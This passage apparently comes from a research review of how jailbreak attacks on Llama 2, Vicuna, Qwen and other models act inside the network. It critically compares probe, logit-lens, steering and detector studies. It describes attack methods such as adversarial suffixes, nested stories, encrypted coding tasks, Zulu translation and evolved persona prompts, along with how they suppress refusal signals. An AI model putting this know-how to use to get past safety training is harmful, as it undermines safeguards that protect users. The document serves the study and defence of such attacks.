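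Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. For each model, they took the five directions that had shifted most at a layer about 80% of the way through the network. They pushed the hidden state at the last prompt token back along each one and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The table gives the mean scores at the highest steering strength on 520 AdvBench requests with suffixes.

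| Model | No steering | Steering back along safety directions | Steering along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The safety directions clearly mattered in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. But in Qwen3, random directions produced a third of the reduction, which suggests that any push this large partly disrupts the attack. The comparison is cleaner at half the strength, where the safety directions lowered Qwen3's score to 0.215 while random ones left it at 0.482. Gemma's suffixes rarely worked, so there was little harm to remove.

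On 100 harmless requests, the same steering caused no refusals in Llama 3.1 or Gemma and a 0.6% refusal rate in Qwen3 at full strength. So few refusals are surprising if the steering just restores a general tendency to refuse, since adding a refusal direction can make models refuse harmless requests too. One explanation is that information about the harm survives the suffix, and the steering lets the model act on it again. A simpler one is that the steering is too weak to make the model refuse an ordinary request, but strong enough to make it refuse a jailbroken one that it was already close to refusing. To distinguish these explanations, harmfulness has to be measured at the suffix or the closing tokens, where both the harm and the attack can affect the model's activations. The suffix cannot change activations at the request's own tokens because it comes after them.

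## What do role-play and rewritten prompts do inside the model?

Role-play and rewritten prompts disguise a harmful request, whereas an adversarial suffix leaves it openly stated. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of attack on Llama 2 chat. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for some stories and task rewrites resembled those of safe requests in every layer, while those for other attacks resembled them only in the early layers. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks lead the model to misclassify harmful requests as safe. Their data would fit a loss of refusal equally well, because the directions they measured correspond to words such as "Sure" and "cannot".

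### Seven attacks on Llama 2 chat

The paper first appeared in November 2024, and a 2025 revision covers five models: Llama 2 chat 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna 1.5, a chat model other researchers built from Llama 2's base models. He and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4 to rewrite each one as a safe request on the same subject. For example, a request about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. They sampled 400 of these prompts and kept 30% for testing.

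They studied seven attacks:

- DeepInception asks for a story within a story, whose characters each contribute a step towards the harmful goal.
- ReNeLLM rewords the request and places it in an ordinary task, such as completing a table.
- CodeChameleon encrypts the request and presents it as a coding problem for the model to decode and solve.
- PAIR uses automated refinement. The paper's example is set in a thriller film.
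- AutoDAN evolves a persona prompt with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising drafts.
- GPTFuzzer starts from jailbreak templates that people wrote and mutates them.
- GCG adds an adversarial suffix.

An automated judge classified each attack as a success or failure, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. The table gives the attack success rates from the revised version and the lower rates for Llama 2 7B from an earlier version.

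| Attack | Llama 2 7B, earlier version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 34% | 41% | 43% | 44% |
| CodeChameleon | 32% | 37% | 45% | 68% |
| DeepInception | 32% | 36% | 32% | 49% |
| PAIR | 21% | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| GPTFuzzer | 16% | 26% | 25% | 58% |
| GCG | 4% | 24% | 26% | 66% |
| AutoDAN | 4% | 23% | 27% | 56% |

Plain AdvBench requests had a 0% success rate on both Llama 2 models. On the 7B model, the story attack and the two task rewrites had the highest success rates in both versions. But the rates for GCG and AutoDAN rose about sixfold between versions, so the gap depends heavily on how the researchers ran and judged the attacks.

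### Which prompts look safe at the last token

He and colleagues trained three kinds of probe at every layer on the hidden state of each prompt's last token. The linear probe is a single-layer classifier. The cluster probe checks whether a hidden state is closer to the centre of the safe prompts or the harmful ones. The PCA probe projects each hidden state onto the main direction of variation and classifies it by whether it falls above or below a threshold. In Llama 2 7B, all three approached 99% accuracy on plain requests from about layer 10.

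The researchers then used the logit lens to turn the probes' directions into words. The safe end of the cluster probe's direction gave "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end gave "cannot" and "Sorry". The PCA probe gave much the same words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate than the others, but its direction gave mostly unrelated fragments.

He and colleagues take these words to confirm that the probes had found a concept of safety. But "Sure" and "cannot" are ways to begin an answer. Llama 2 refuses the harmful AdvBench requests and presumably answers most of the safe ones, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting an upcoming refusal. This is plausible at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group mainly by whether the model refuses.

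When the researchers ran the jailbreak prompts through the probes, most attacks looked safe in roughly the first 10 layers. The probes are least accurate there, so these early readings deserve less weight. In roughly the last 10 layers of Llama 2 7B, the results differed by attack. DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts still looked safe, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts looked harmful by the end, and GPTFuzzer prompts lay near the boundary between safe and harmful.

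The logit lens gave similar results for individual prompts. For safe requests, words such as "Sure" ranked high from about layer 18, and no refusal words appeared. DeepInception and ReNeLLM prompts also produced no refusal words, but some of their top words were specific to the task, such as "Layer" for a layered story or "def", which begins a Python function. Some GCG prompts had both "Sure" and "Sorry" among the top five words, but the affirmative words were well ahead in the last few layers.

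A safe probe reading is less informative for a story prompt than for a plain request. Llama 2 can agree to write science fiction and then write a harmless story, which may be one reason DeepInception failed on 64% of requests even though its probe readings looked so safe. The prompts also look nothing like the short requests used to train the probes, so some of the readings could reflect the prompts' format.

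### Refusing first and complying later

The PAIR results are harder to explain. For some PAIR prompts and a few task rewrites, the logit lens showed no affirmative words. Refusal words ranked high from the middle layers to the last one, as they do for a plain harmful request. The model seemed about to refuse these prompts, even though the researchers had checked which attacks succeeded.

One explanation is that the model refuses first and complies later. To study this, He and colleagues recorded the probe's reading at layer 25 for each token of individual answers, along with the activity of two attention heads, one associated with refusal and one with affirmation.

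For a safe request, the affirmation head stayed active and the reading stayed on the affirmative side throughout the answer. For a plain harmful request, the refusal head was strongly active at the start, while the model wrote its apology. A DeepInception example looked much like the safe request throughout.

In one AutoDAN example, Llama 2 7B began with an apology, and the refusal head and probe reading both looked as they would in an ordinary refusal. After a certain point, the refusal signal was no longer elevated, the probe reading was no longer negative, and the model started giving useful instructions for the harmful task. Meta had seen similar behaviour in intermediate versions of Llama 2 chat and reported that the latest models no longer did it, but an attack can evidently bring it back.

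Late compliance does happen in Llama 2 7B and could explain the PAIR prompts, but this explanation relies on an analogy with the DeepInception and AutoDAN examples. He and colleagues describe those examples in their text, while the PAIR example appears only in a figure, without comment. The refusal readings could also come from failed PAIR prompts, if the analysed set included any, since PAIR failed on 70% of requests to this model. Comparing each prompt's first-token reading with its complete answer would show which explanation is right.

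The AutoDAN example also shows a limit of measuring a jailbreak only at the last prompt token, because the refusal signal can be strong there even when the answer turns out to be harmful. Readings taken during the answer are also hard to interpret, because the probe was trained on the ends of prompts. Its reading may have stopped being negative only because the text no longer resembled the start of a refusal, which wouldn't show that the model now represented the task as safe.

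### The heads that favour "Sorry" and "Sure"

To find which components push the model towards refusing, He and colleagues calculated a refusal score for every attention head and MLP layer. For a component *c* and a prompt *x*, the score is

$$rs_c(x) = c(x)\cdot u_{\text{refuse}} - c(x)\cdot u_{\text{affirm}}$$

where *c(x)* is the component's output, and each *u* is the vector that the model's final step uses to score a particular word. If a head adds 2 to the score of "cannot" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Sure", its refusal score is 3. The researchers took the two words from the opposite ends of the probe's direction and averaged the scores over many prompts.

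Only a few attention heads in Llama 2 7B had large scores. Head 14 in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and head 4 in layer 26 contributed most to affirmation on safe ones. The researchers converted both heads' outputs into words. The refusal head produced "sorry" and parts of other apologies on harmful requests, and greetings such as "Hello" on safe ones. The affirmation head produced words that might open a document, such as "Introduction", on safe requests, and fragments with no clear meaning on harmful ones.

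Layer 22 stood out among the MLP layers for its contribution to affirmation on safe requests, but no single MLP layer contributed much to refusal on harmful ones.

The researchers then measured the two heads' responses under each attack. They divided each head's values by its maximum, so 1 is the strongest response and values around 0 mean little or no response.

| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
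|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Only the story attack and the two task rewrites clearly suppressed the refusal signal and strengthened the affirmation signal. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, while GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN barely activated the affirmation head. These results don't support the conclusion of He et al. that every attack does both. Several values also tie at exactly 1.00, which would be unusual if the researchers had only divided by a maximum. They may have also capped the values, which could hide differences between the strongest responses.

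GCG and PAIR have almost identical values for both heads, yet some GCG prompts led to "Sure" and some PAIR prompts led only to refusal words. Other components must therefore help determine the first word. One candidate is the layer 22 MLP, which pushed away from refusal most strongly under ReNeLLM, followed by DeepInception, CodeChameleon and GCG. It still pushed towards refusal under AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer.

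He et al. also report a strong correlation between changes in these components and how safe a prompt looks to the probes. The table fits this fairly well. The affirmation value exceeds the refusal value for only three attacks (DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon), the same three that look safe in every layer. This comparison is rough, because each head has its own scale.

However, the method itself produces some of this correlation. The researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words for the refusal score, so both measurements partly depend on that direction. In the late layers, the heads also add their output to the hidden states that the probes classify. If the safe end of a probe's direction corresponds to "Sure", a component that pushes towards "Sure" will tend to make the probe classify the hidden state as safe.

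The refusal score measures only a component's direct effect on the chosen words. This helps explain why the important heads here are in layers 21 and 26, while the refusal-triggering heads found with activation patching are in layers 5 to 10 and can act through later components. The experiments did not switch the heads in layers 21 and 26 on or off during a jailbreak, so the evidence about them is only correlational.

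*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) adds causal evidence from three model families. The study paired each harmful request with a harmless one that kept its topic, form and requested output, then compared how persona, scenario and suffix segments changed the hidden states. Reversing some of the changes that role-play had caused made the models refuse again, so those changes affect the answer, at least in those models. The pairing also controls for topic and format better than comparing a long story with a short request.

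### Larger models and Vicuna

The 13B version of Llama 2 chat had important heads in layers 31 and 37, and the probes gave patterns similar to the 7B model's. Average success across the seven attacks was about 31% on the 7B model and 34% on the 13B model. He et al. conclude that more weights do not make a model more resistant. That is reasonable for these two sizes, but they did not test the 70B model.

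They also found that Vicuna's most important refusal and affirmation heads are in the same places as those in the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. They infer that fine-tuning barely changes the refusal circuit. Vicuna and Llama 2 chat were fine-tuned separately from the same base models, so a likely reason for the match is that the heads took on something like these roles during pretraining. Testing the base models would help settle this.

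The heads may be in the same places, but their activity is less predictive of Vicuna's behaviour. In Vicuna 7B, the refusal head stayed at full strength under GCG, ReNeLLM, GPTFuzzer and CodeChameleon, even though these attacks succeeded between 44% and 68% of the time. (The value for CodeChameleon is 1.06, which should be impossible on a scale that ends at 1.) The head also had a value of 0.43 on safe requests, compared with −0.08 in Llama 2. An active refusal head evidently isn't enough to make Vicuna refuse, and given the GCG results, it may not be enough in Llama 2 either.

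*JailbreakScope*, a paper by He, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, continues the team's line of work. It again combines hidden states with component analysis, and it describes the mechanisms behind jailbreaks as still not well understood.

### Is harm recognised early and the link to refusal lost later?

A few months before *JailbreakLens*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, arguing that jailbreaks leave harmfulness recognition intact. They proposed that the early layers detect whether a request is harmful, the middle layers link harm to negative words, and the late layers turn those words into the opening of a refusal. In their account, jailbreaks disrupt the link made in the middle layers.

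For the first stage, Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using the hidden state at the last position in each layer. The harmful requests came from three public collections, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy passed 95% after the first few layers in both base and chat models, so the researchers concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining.

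They then added jailbreak prompts made with GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception, and trained classifiers to label each prompt as harmless, plainly harmful or a jailbreak. For Llama 2 7B chat, a linear classifier was right 31% of the time before the first layer, which is about chance. It reached 85% after layer 0, 98% after layer 2 and over 99% after layer 5. Classifiers for the 13B and 70B models reached 99.8% by layer 5.

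The classifier results don't justify Zhou and colleagues' inference that jailbreaks are unlikely to stop the model from representing a request as harmful. The classifiers had a separate label for jailbreaks, so they could do well by detecting a gibberish suffix or a long story, however the model represented the request. The same kind of classifier could even tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's, with an average accuracy of about 96% across the layers of Llama 2 7B.

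He et al. instead classified each jailbreak as either safe or harmful, and most fell on the safe side of the boundary in the early layers. Both results can be true, since a prompt can be easy to identify as a jailbreak and still lie closer to the safe group than to the harmful one.

The evidence for the second stage comes from the logit lens. In Llama 2 7B chat, positive or negative words appeared from about layer 16 to layer 24 and then developed into the first word of the answer. The middle layers of the Llama 2 base model instead favoured neutral words such as "answer" for both harmful and harmless inputs. This difference fits the idea that chat training connects harmful requests to refusal words. It is stronger evidence than the classifiers provide because it compares the base and chat models.

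To measure how uniform the middle-layer words are, Zhou and colleagues took the five highest-ranked words for each harmful request at a given layer, then found the five words that appeared most often across all *N* requests. If word *t* appears *f(t)* times, the consistency of the layer is

$$C = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{f(t)}{N}$$

where *T* is the set of those five words. If each of them appeared in the top five for 80 out of 100 requests, the consistency would be 0.8. Llama 2 7B averaged 0.66 over eight middle layers and the 13B model averaged 0.81, compared with 0.25 for Vicuna 7B.

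Across seven models, those with higher consistency tended to have lower jailbreak success rates (correlation −0.81). But the three Meta chat models all had high consistency and very low success rates, so the correlation mostly reflects a difference between Meta's models and the others. Meta's training could have caused both the high consistency and the low success rates.

Jailbreak prompts disrupted the second stage most clearly in Mistral and Vicuna, where they replaced some of the negative middle-layer words with positive ones. Llama 2 mostly resisted, and where an attack did disturb the middle layers, the later layers could restore the refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled attacks succeeded on 4.7% of attempts against the 7B model and 1.0% against the 13B model. For the same three methods on the 7B model, He and colleagues report 23% to 36%. The two papers probably used prompts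 of different strength, and Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest possible harm score.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to cause the failure directly with a method they call logit grafting. While the model processed a harmful prompt, they replaced its last hidden state in one middle layer with an average from five harmless requests. They did this only for the first token of the answer and then let the model continue.

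| Model | Plain harmful requests | Plain, with grafting | Jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak prompts, with grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.4% | 78.8% | 65.3% | 90.7% |

They take the increases as proof that jailbreaks work by disrupting the middle-layer link. The results support this better for Vicuna than for Llama 2. Copying in a state from harmless requests should make an affirmative first word more likely in any model, whether or not real jailbreaks act in the same place. Even with that state copied in, Llama 2 7B almost always avoided giving a harmful answer to plain harmful requests, presumably by returning to a refusal.

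Grafting was much more effective when the prompt was already a jailbreak, raising the 7B model's rate more than fourfold. The jailbreak text stays in the context while the model writes the rest of its answer, so it can keep making a refusal less likely after the first word. An attack on Llama 2 apparently has to prevent a refusal both at the start of the answer and later on.

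## Do different attack types work in the same way inside the model?

Different attack types probably work in different ways, at least in Llama 2 chat. Adversarial suffixes and persona templates seem to weaken refusal while leaving the model's recognition that a request is harmful mostly intact. Persuasion often also weakens that recognition. Some studies argue that successful jailbreaks share one mechanism, but they measure it at the end of the prompt, where a weaker harmfulness signal is hard to distinguish from a weaker refusal signal.

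### Suffixes, persona templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness and refusal scores to compare three kinds of attack: suffixes from GCG, templates from GPTFuzzer, and persuasion prompts. The paper's example of a template describes a brash persona and ends with the harmful request in its original wording. The persuasion prompts reword the whole request. In one example, a request for a plan to hack a government database becomes an invitation to a thought exercise about cybersecurity.

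Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but some of these prompts kept a high harmfulness score. Some persuasion prompts had a negative harmfulness score, so their hidden states were closer to those of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that not every jailbreak reverses the model's judgement of harm. They don't say which of their three models they used for this comparison.

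Latent Guard classifies a prompt as harmful if its harmfulness score is positive. The researchers tested it for each model on prompts that had successfully jailbroken that model, so the results are model-specific. The table shows the share of these prompts that Latent Guard classified as harmful.

| Model | Suffix | Persona template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
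| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

On Llama 2, every suffix and template prompt had a positive harmfulness score, even though the model answered it. More than half of the persuasion prompts did not have a positive score. One likely reason is that suffixes and templates keep the harmful request word for word, while persuasion removes most of the wording that identifies it as harmful. Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, flagged none of the persuasion prompts that worked on Llama 2.

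Rewriting may also have made some persuasion prompts less harmful. The hacking example asks partly about preventive measures, so a model that scored it as less harmful than the original would be partly right.

The ranking of attacks varies by model. In Qwen2, template prompts looked harmless most often, and persuasion was easier to detect. So a finding that templates leave the model's ability to recognize harm intact may hold for Llama 2 but not for other models.

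The two perfect scores on Llama 2 are less impressive because its version of Latent Guard tends to flag unfamiliar text, including most of the safe messages in ToxicChat. It flagged 72.7% of the unsafe ones. The versions for the other two models flagged about a third of the unsafe messages and no more than a fifth of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's detector generalises better because the model's harmfulness directions are more alike across categories, but a general tendency to label text harmful could also explain the results.

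A gibberish suffix or a long persona description is also unfamiliar text. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to attach the same suffixes and templates to harmless requests and check that the score turns negative. Latent Guard did correctly classify all the harmless questions that Llama 2 had wrongly refused. But those questions came from XSTest, which also supplied some of the examples that define the harmless centre, so they were familiar.

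The detector misses 58.4% of successful persuasion prompts. This result is more convincing if the detector tends to flag anything unusual, because the prompts it misses then probably have hidden states close to those of harmless requests.

### Do jailbreaks add a second signal?

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues propose in *JBShield* (USENIX Security, 2025) that all jailbreaks work in much the same way. In their account, the model recognises the harm in a jailbreak prompt as it would in a plain request, but the prompt also activates a signal that favours compliance and overrides this recognition. They tested this on Llama 2 7B chat, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and two Vicuna models.

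They call the first signal the toxic concept. To extract it, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, took the hidden state of each prompt's last token at one layer, and subtracted within each pair. They then found the direction *v* of length 1 that captures as much of these differences as possible:

$$v=\underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big(h_i^{\text{harmful}}-h_i^{\text{harmless}}\big)\cdot u\Big)^2$$

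The vector *v* is the top singular vector of the table of differences. When the differences mostly agree, it points in nearly the same direction as the ordinary difference of means. For instance, if two pairs give the differences (2, 0) and (2, 1), *v* is about (0.97, 0.26), and their average, (2, 0.5), points in almost the same direction.

The researchers calculated the jailbreak concept in the same way, using jailbreak prompts minus plain harmful ones. They also repeated the calculation for the toxic concept with jailbreak prompts minus harmless ones, to check whether the same concept appeared. They then converted each direction into the words it makes more likely, much as the logit lens does.

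The study used nine attacks. Four are GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and Base64 encoding. The other five are jailbreaks shared online, translation into Zulu, Simple Adaptive Attacks (a handwritten template with a suffix found by search), DrAttack (which splits the request and has the model reassemble it) and Puzzler (which gives only clues to the request). The table gives the readable words for Llama 2 at layer 22 and the detector's accuracy.

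| Attack | Toxic concept | Jailbreak concept | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared online | Hello, I, Language | welcome, hi | 84% |
| GCG | Sorry, I, cannot | press, in | 82% |
| Simple Adaptive Attacks | limits | press, in | 93% |
| AutoDAN | Sorry, cannot, I | no clear words | 98% |
| PAIR | Sorry, cannot, I | yes, thanks | 87% |
| DrAttack | I, cannot | thanks, yes | 99% |
| Puzzler | unable, Cannot | yes, prove | 81% |
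| Zulu | sorry | translate, meaning | 91% |
| Base64 | Base, Hi | hi, sure, yes | 92% |

Plain harmful requests to Llama 2 gave "Sorry", "cannot" and "I". These words express refusal, so they are weak evidence that the model recognises toxicity. The evidence is stronger in Mistral, where plain harmful requests gave "caution" and "warning", and in Llama 3, where several attacks gave "Illegal" and "unethical". Zhang and colleagues mention this difference between models but don't treat it as a problem for their interpretation.

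If we take the Llama 2 words at face value, six of the nine attacks leave at least part of the refusal signal in place. This is probably partly because the researchers kept one prompt per harmful request for most attacks and apparently did not remove the prompts that failed. In their tests, PAIR succeeded on 30% of attempts against Llama 2 and Zulu on 14%, so most of the PAIR and Zulu prompts would have led to an ordinary refusal.

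One test used only successful prompts. Of 100 jailbreaks found online that had worked on all five models, 30 were used for calibration and the other 70 for testing the detector. Its accuracy on Llama 2 was again 84%. Since the detector requires both concepts to be active, most of these prompts must have activated the toxic one.

### What counts as an active concept

The detector compares a new prompt with the average harmless prompt and the average plain harmful prompt:

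$$s_{\text{toxic}}=\cos\big(h-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\,v_{\text{toxic}}\big),\qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}}=\cos\big(h-\bar h_{\text{harmful}},\,v_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

It flags a jailbreak if both scores exceed their thresholds. The researchers set these thresholds from 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts for each attack.

A cosine measures direction and ignores length. Suppose the average harmless prompt is at (1, 1) and the toxic direction is (1, 0). Measured from that average, prompts at (3, 2) and (1.2, 1.1) both have a cosine of 0.89 with the toxic direction, although the second is much closer to the average. An "active" toxic concept can therefore be far weaker than it would be for a plain harmful request. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with jailbreaks that substantially weaken the toxic signal without removing it.

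The best support for their account on Llama 2 comes from a control with harmless content. They replaced the harmful request in each of 850 AutoDAN prompts with a harmless one and kept the rest of the role-play text. The detector found the toxic concept in only 23 of these prompts (2.7%). With harmful requests, it detected about 98% of AutoDAN prompts, and it counts a prompt as detected only if the toxic concept is active. So something in the hidden state at the end of the prompt still depends on whether the content is harmful.

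This result matters even if the toxic concept in Llama 2 is a refusal signal. For the signal to appear with harmful content but not with harmless content in the same role-play, the model must have distinguished the two at some earlier point. Failed attacks can't account for the whole result, since AutoDAN succeeded on 60% of attempts against Llama 2 in the same paper. If the detector catches 98% of all AutoDAN prompts, it must therefore catch nearly all the successful ones.

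The control failed in Mistral and Vicuna 13B, where the detector found the toxic concept in 692 and 686 of the 850 harmless role-play prompts, respectively. The role-play text alone was apparently enough to activate the concept in those two models.

The jailbreak concept is harder to interpret as one mechanism. Zhang and colleagues calculated it separately for each attack, and in Llama 2 the words associated with it range from "yes" for PAIR to "translate" for Zulu. Subtracting plain harmful requests from jailbreak prompts leaves everything that differs between them, including the language, length and format. "Translate" probably describes the task the model has recognised, and there is no reason to think it overrides a safety signal.

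In Mistral, a detector calibrated on one attack usually worked on the others, with an accuracy above 84% in most combinations. It did badly on Puzzler, where accuracy was around 75% and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, fell below 0.2. The attacks evidently have something in common in Mistral, which could be a shared push towards compliance or just that none of them looks like a short, direct request. The paper doesn't report this transfer test for Llama 2.

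Detection rates vary much more between attacks for GradSafe, another detector, which Zhang and colleagues ran as a baseline. GradSafe looks for patterns in the model's gradients that separate harmful from harmless inputs. On Llama 2, it detected 97% of GCG prompts and 96% of AutoDAN prompts, but 62% of PAIR prompts, 18% of Puzzler prompts and none from DrAttack, Zulu, Base64 or Simple Adaptive Attacks. The pattern GradSafe relies on is therefore present in almost all GCG and AutoDAN prompts but missing from those of the last four attacks.

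### Pushing the two concepts back

Zhang and colleagues also changed the hidden states when the detector flagged a prompt. They added the toxic direction at one layer and subtracted the jailbreak direction at another, setting the strength of each change from the average difference between the relevant groups of prompts. For five of the attacks (GCG, Simple Adaptive Attacks, AutoDAN, PAIR and DrAttack), they generated new prompts against the defended model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones.

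The table gives the attack success rates on Llama 2 with no change, with each change alone, and with both.

| Attack | No change | Jailbreak direction subtracted | Toxic direction added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared online | 26% | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| GCG | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Simple Adaptive Attacks | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 22% | 8% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 32% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
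| Puzzler | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 14% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Base64 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

We can learn little about how jailbreaks work from the column for the toxic direction. In Llama 2, this direction promotes the words "Sorry" and "cannot", so adding it should produce refusals regardless of what the attack does inside the model.

Subtracting the jailbreak direction is more informative because it removes part of what the attack added. Subtraction alone completely stopped GCG, AutoDAN and four other attacks, but it only reduced PAIR's success rate from 30% to 22%. On Llama 2, PAIR therefore seems either to depend less on a single added direction or to depend on one that varies more from prompt to prompt. This wouldn't be surprising, because each PAIR prompt is a new piece of writing.

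This comparison is tentative for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control with random directions of the same size, and such directions had some effect in the steering experiment on Qwen3. They also used only 50 prompts for most attacks, so the drop for PAIR amounts to four prompts.

### Do successful attacks move towards harmless prompts?

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) suggests a different common property: successful attacks move a prompt's hidden state further towards those of harmless prompts than failed attacks do.

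They used the 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that Zheng and colleagues had written as matched pairs. For each question, they took the final layer's hidden state at the last token and reduced it to two numbers with PCA. In Llama 2 7B chat, those two components contained about 50% of the total variation, and 86% of that was variation between the harmful and harmless groups. If *c_r* is the centre of the harmful questions, which the model should refuse, and *c_a* is the centre of the harmless ones, the acceptance direction is

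$$e_a=\frac{c_a-c_r}{\lVert c_a-c_r\rVert}$$

They then measured how far GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR moved 100 AdvBench requests along this direction. The table gives these distances as percentages, where 0% is level with the harmful centre and 100% is level with the harmless one.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 6% | 1% |
| GCG, failed | 20% | 17% |
| GCG, succeeded | 50% | 53% |
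| AutoDAN, failed | 17% | 35% |
| AutoDAN, succeeded | 49% | 51% |
| PAIR, failed | 59% | 55% |
| PAIR, succeeded | 68% | 59% |

Within each attack, the successful prompts moved further than the failed ones, as Lin and colleagues predicted. Successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts both ended up about halfway between the centres. GCG's gibberish suffixes and AutoDAN's evolved persona prompts have little in common as text, so this is decent evidence that they affect the final hidden state in a similar way.

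PAIR fits this pattern much less well. On both models, failed PAIR prompts moved further along the acceptance direction than successful GCG prompts did. Distance along that direction therefore can't explain success across attack types, even if it helps explain success within one. Part of the reason may be that Lin and colleagues counted unrelated answers as failures. If PAIR's rewriting removed the harmful part of a request, the model would accept the prompt and give a harmless answer. The attack would then count as a failure even though the last token's representation had moved far along the acceptance direction.

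The groups of successful prompts are also small. Of the 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on six for each Llama 2 model, and AutoDAN succeeded on 11 for the 7B model and five for the 13B. One more success could change an average over five or six prompts a lot.

To test the idea more directly, Lin and colleagues changed the attacks' objective from producing an affirmative opening to moving the prompt as far as possible along the acceptance direction. On 520 AdvBench requests, this raised GCG's success rate from 41.0% to 69.4% on the 7B model and from 26.2% to 62.3% on the 13B model. AutoDAN's success rate barely changed, going from 13.1% to 15.0% on the 7B model and from 5.2% to 4.8% on the 13B model. The researchers think AutoDAN relies too heavily on random variation to benefit from the new objective.

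The GCG result shows that moving a prompt in this direction helps to jailbreak Llama 2 but isn't enough on its own. On the 7B model, the prompts that failed under the new search had moved 64% of the way to the harmless centre on average, further than the prompts that succeeded under ordinary GCG.

Lin and colleagues' paraphrasing results suggest that their two components don't represent harmfulness, although they interpret them that way. They had a language model reword the attack prompts before passing them to Llama 2, and the success rate of the improved GCG fell from 75% to 5%. The rewording changed the prompts' positions substantially on the first two components and much less on the rest. Lin and colleagues conclude that what a model treats as harmful isn't closely related to a prompt's overall meaning.

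A simpler explanation is that these components mostly track whether the model is about to refuse. Rewording a suffix destroys its effect, so the model refuses again and the hidden state changes accordingly, even if the request is just as harmful as before. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar objection to this kind of evidence in general, noting that jailbreak and harmless prompts may look alike at the last prompt token simply because the model accepts both.

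The direction also seems to be specific to each model. Of 100 prompts that the improved search produced against Llama 2 7B, only one worked on Llama 2 13B, although both models have the same training data and nearly the same safety training. The attacks may work in a similar way in both models, but each model needs its own prompts.

### Jailbreaks in a toy model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) make a cleaner case for one shared mechanism in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every instruction combines a task with the thing to perform it on. Neither part is unsafe by itself. For example, asking how to design a bomb is unsafe, but asking how to design a cycle or asking for the history of bombs is fine. Once the models could follow instructions, the researchers trained them to output a null token for unsafe combinations,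 as a stand-in for refusal.

This let them build each kind of jailbreak deliberately. For competing objectives, they combined a safe task with an unsafe one. For mismatched generalisation, they used new names for tasks that the model knew but that its safety training did not cover. They also added optimised vectors to the input, a rough equivalent of an adversarial suffix.

For each prompt, they compared its distance from the average unsafe prompt with its distance from the average safe one:

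$$\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu_{\text{safe}}\rVert$$

Here *a(x)* is the average output of an MLP layer for the prompt and each *μ* is a group average. A positive value means the prompt is closer to the safe group. Ordinary unsafe prompts gave clearly negative values after safety training. Every type of successful attack moved prompts towards the safe group, and stronger attacks moved them further. Prompts using the strongest attack, a competing-objectives attack with a 97% success rate, were much closer to safe prompts than those using the weakest, which succeeded 32% of the time.

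To find out why, Jain and colleagues subtracted the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, which isolates what the training added. This difference had a large effect on unsafe prompts but almost none on safe prompts or successful jailbreaks. In the toy model, then, safety training adds a transformation that responds to unsafe inputs, and every attack works by failing to trigger it.

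The paper uses Llama 2 only to check the first half of this account. Using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, it confirms that the two kinds form separate clusters in the deeper layers of Llama 2 7B chat. It does not apply the jailbreak analysis to this model.

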